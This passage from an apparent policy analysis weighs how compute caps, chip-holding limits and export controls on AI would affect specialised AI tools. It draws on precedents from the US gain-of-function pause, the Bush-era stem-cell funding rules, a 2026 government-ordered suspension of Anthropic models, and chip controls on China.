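to break even. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and $20 billion to design. With sales of 5 million the company must charge $9,000, and with sales of 1 million it must charge $25,000. These costs are invented, but even the higher one is below the roughly $31,000 per H100 that MIRI's figures imply for 2025. A seller with a profit margin that wide could lose most of its customers without raising its price. It would, however, have less money for designing the next chip.

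In the short run a cap would release chips. Suppose narrower tools now use 5 percent of the world's AI chips, and a cap doubles their share to 10 percent. Suppose also that the total supply would double every year without the cap but grows by only 30 percent a year with it. Narrower tools would have more chips under the cap for the first

ln 2 / ln(2/1.3) ≈ 1.6 years,

and fewer after that. If their share rose to 20 percent instead, the advantage would last 3.2 years. The real shares and growth rates could be quite different, but a six-month pause would probably end while narrower tools were still ahead, whereas a cap lasting decades probably would not.

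Demand for chips might fall less than this example assumes, because companies could still run their existing models under a limit on training, and selling access to those models takes a lot of chips. A limit that also covered running models, like the one Aguirre proposes, would reduce demand more.

A restriction might also reduce the supply of free base models. Google and Alibaba publish small models partly because they already have the staff, data and equipment for large ones. If they stopped, somebody else would have to pay to train the small ones. MIRI's cost estimate of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP implies about $400,000 for a training run the size of Gemma 2 9B's, and Epoch AI's higher estimate implies a few million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to that, but a group of social networks could still afford it. So base models for moderation don't depend on investors'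 hopes for general AI the way a new generation of chips might.

### A limit on holding chips

Scher and colleagues propose that nobody be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site, to prevent secret training runs. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory.

Sixteen H100 chips are more than enough to make most specialised tools. At the speed MIRI assumes, they perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations a day. A law school could use them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on Lawma's 2 billion tokens of court decisions in under two hours. A hospital could train a model like the smaller version of Lang1 from scratch in about three days, or about a week if the chips ran at half that speed.

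Running a tool for millions of users takes more chips. With 16 chips, Gemma 4 31B could process about 1.1 million posts a day at the rate Majumdar and colleagues measured. Bluesky would need 53 chips to process all its posts, so it would have to put them in a monitored data centre. That would be a small change for a company that already rents its computing, as many start-ups do, provided that its provider accepted inspections.

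A hospital that keeps patients' records on its own machines would have a harder choice. It could stay under the limit, move the records to a monitored site, or let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant controls that can check how a chip is being used. A hospital might be willing to show inspectors what kind of program it was running but not the records the program was reading.

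The limit would also allow fewer chips as they got faster, because it is measured in computing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two of the 16 H100s allowed, so a single server with eight chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, would exceed the limit. Hospitals in countries outside the agreement could be even worse off, because its members would restrict exports of AI chips to those countries.

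### What happened when governments restricted research

#### Dangerous viruses

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a virus a new or stronger ability. The health department's guide, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), limits the pause to experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and excludes computer modelling and most surveillance of natural viruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, initially identified 18 projects that might be affected.

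The pause soon affected work that few people considered dangerous. During a MERS outbreak, Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, wanted to adapt the virus to mice because scientists had no rodent in which to test treatments. KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that Subbarao warned the pause would stop this research. Another scientist, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, was ordered to stop projects that included tracking the flu viruses then circulating, although the official guide published the next month said that such surveillance should continue.

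The MERS experiments restarted after about two months. At a public meeting in December, coronavirus researchers argued that their changes made the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed. The next day the NIH told several of the researchers that they could resume, according to GBH's *NIH allows restart of MERS research that had been questioned* (2014). *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reports that some influenza work also restarted.

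Other projects waited far longer. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives a final count of 21 paused studies, of which 10 eventually received funding through exemptions. The government had planned to finish its review in 12 months, but the pause lasted 38 months, until the NIH lifted it with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had started much of the controversy, never applied for an exemption and was still hoping to resubmit his proposals when the pause ended.

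A compute cap would cause less of this confusion because a company can calculate the compute of a training run before starting it, while officials had to guess what a virus experiment might produce. A platform that wanted to fine-tune Gemma would know it was well under the limit.

The virus pause is a better guide to exemptions for training above a cap, because officials would again have to judge what a project was likely to produce. The MERS researchers had an unusually strong case because an outbreak was under way and a leading critic was on their side. Exempt work also had to be "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". A drug-discovery model might pass such a test, but a better model for detecting rude comments almost certainly would not.

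#### Embryonic stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal grants to study existing cell lines (colonies of cells that keep multiplying), but not to create or study new ones. They could still do both with private or state money.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 early studies of these cells. American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields, so they needed a comparison. They chose RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy didn't touch. If S is the number of American papers per foreign paper on stem cells and R is the same ratio for RNA interference, the effect is

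(S after / S before) / (R after / R before).

Suppose both ratios started at 1. If R fell to 0.9 and S to 0.54, the result would be 0.54/0.9, or 0.6, meaning that American stem-cell research was 40 percent below what the comparison predicts.

The actual shortfall was about 35 to 40 percent. It was close to 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, though in 2007 alone it was too small to distinguish from zero. The shortfall was smaller at leading universities (about 33 percent, against 46 percent at others), and they recovered almost completely. By 2006 Harvard had about $50 million from donors for its stem-cell institute, though it had to keep this research physically separate from anything that used federal money. Smaller institutions could rarely raise such sums. A low compute cap with exemptions might also favour large organisations, since they have the most resources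 for lawyers and long applications.

By contrast, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect on American research, based on a count of 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. The table gives shares of the world's papers from about 1999 to 2010.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
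|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A paper can cite an early stem-cell study without using stem cells itself. The period covered also matters. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a deep fall in 2002 would hardly show in a total that runs to 2010. Most plausibly, the policy set American scientists back for two or three years, after which other money and foreign partners made up most of the loss.

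The countries with tight rules, many of which banned the research, are a closer match for a compute cap. Their scientists produced 11 percent of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 28 percent of those on other stem cells. They fell far behind in the restricted field but kept their place in the neighbouring one. If AI followed the same pattern, a cap would severely hold back the largest models but have little effect on specialised tools below the limit.

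In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, Moon and Cho (2014) looked for the same pattern within American research. They found that the American share of papers on deriving new cell lines, the work that Bush's policy targeted, fell from 25 percent before 2002 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, while the American share rose from 25 to about 32 percent both in studies of how the cells specialise and in studies of medical uses. This fits the idea that researchers moved to permitted work. But the fall could be chance, because it was from about 2 papers out of 8 to 5 out of 36, counting a paper once for each country involved. There is firmer evidence that Americans contributed a smaller share of that work in 2002–2005 than of the field as a whole.

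The policy may also have harmed neighbouring research. Furman and colleagues found that the American share of papers building on other stem-cell studies started to fall in 2003. The policy may have discouraged scientists from entering any part of the field, or the decline may have been part of the general spread of science to other countries.

Some of the ways researchers got around Bush's stem-cell policy would not work under a worldwide compute cap. American states spent $250 million on embryonic stem-cell research in 2007, and Americans wrote almost 30 percent of their papers on it with foreign co-authors. Under a worldwide cap, a training run above the limit would be illegal even with state money or a foreign partner. If only one country had a cap, developers could still work with foreign partners, and some probably would.

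### The withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Associated Press (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic could not be sure of complying if it kept serving Americans, so it turned off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). American users such as hospitals therefore lost access too.

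Few products can have depended on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 when the US ordered Anthropic to shut them down. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and Anthropic had let only selected customers use Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available. Products that ran on older Claude models were unaffected, and companies that had just switched to Fable 5 could switch back, with some loss of quality.

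The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, then withdrew the controls after officials reassessed the risk, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then, work that could use no other model had been stopped for 19 days.

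A limit on training would do nearly the opposite, since it would leave existing models running and hold back new ones. The withdrawal is better evidence of the risk from rules that a company cannot apply selectively. If governments banned the use of AI for AI research, for example, a developer that could not tell such work from ordinary programming might block both. A limit on compute avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on who the user is or what they are doing.

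### Chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers have had less compute than their American rivals and have trailed them by several months. But they have still produced some of the small open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family, that narrower tools now run on.

Scarce chips may have encouraged Chinese companies to work on efficient models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, probably with far less training compute. But these companies might have built efficient models anyway, since such models are cheaper to run and easier to give away. The companies could also learn from stronger American models.

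Chip controls are harder on narrower tools than a training limit would be. They reduce the total number of advanced chips in a country, including those used to run models, so a Chinese hospital has to compete with AI developers like Moonshot for the remaining supply. A limit on the size of training runs would not restrict the hospital's chips, and it would stop the largest developers from using all of theirs on a single model. It would affect narrower tools the way chip controls do only if it also drove away the investors who pay for new chips.
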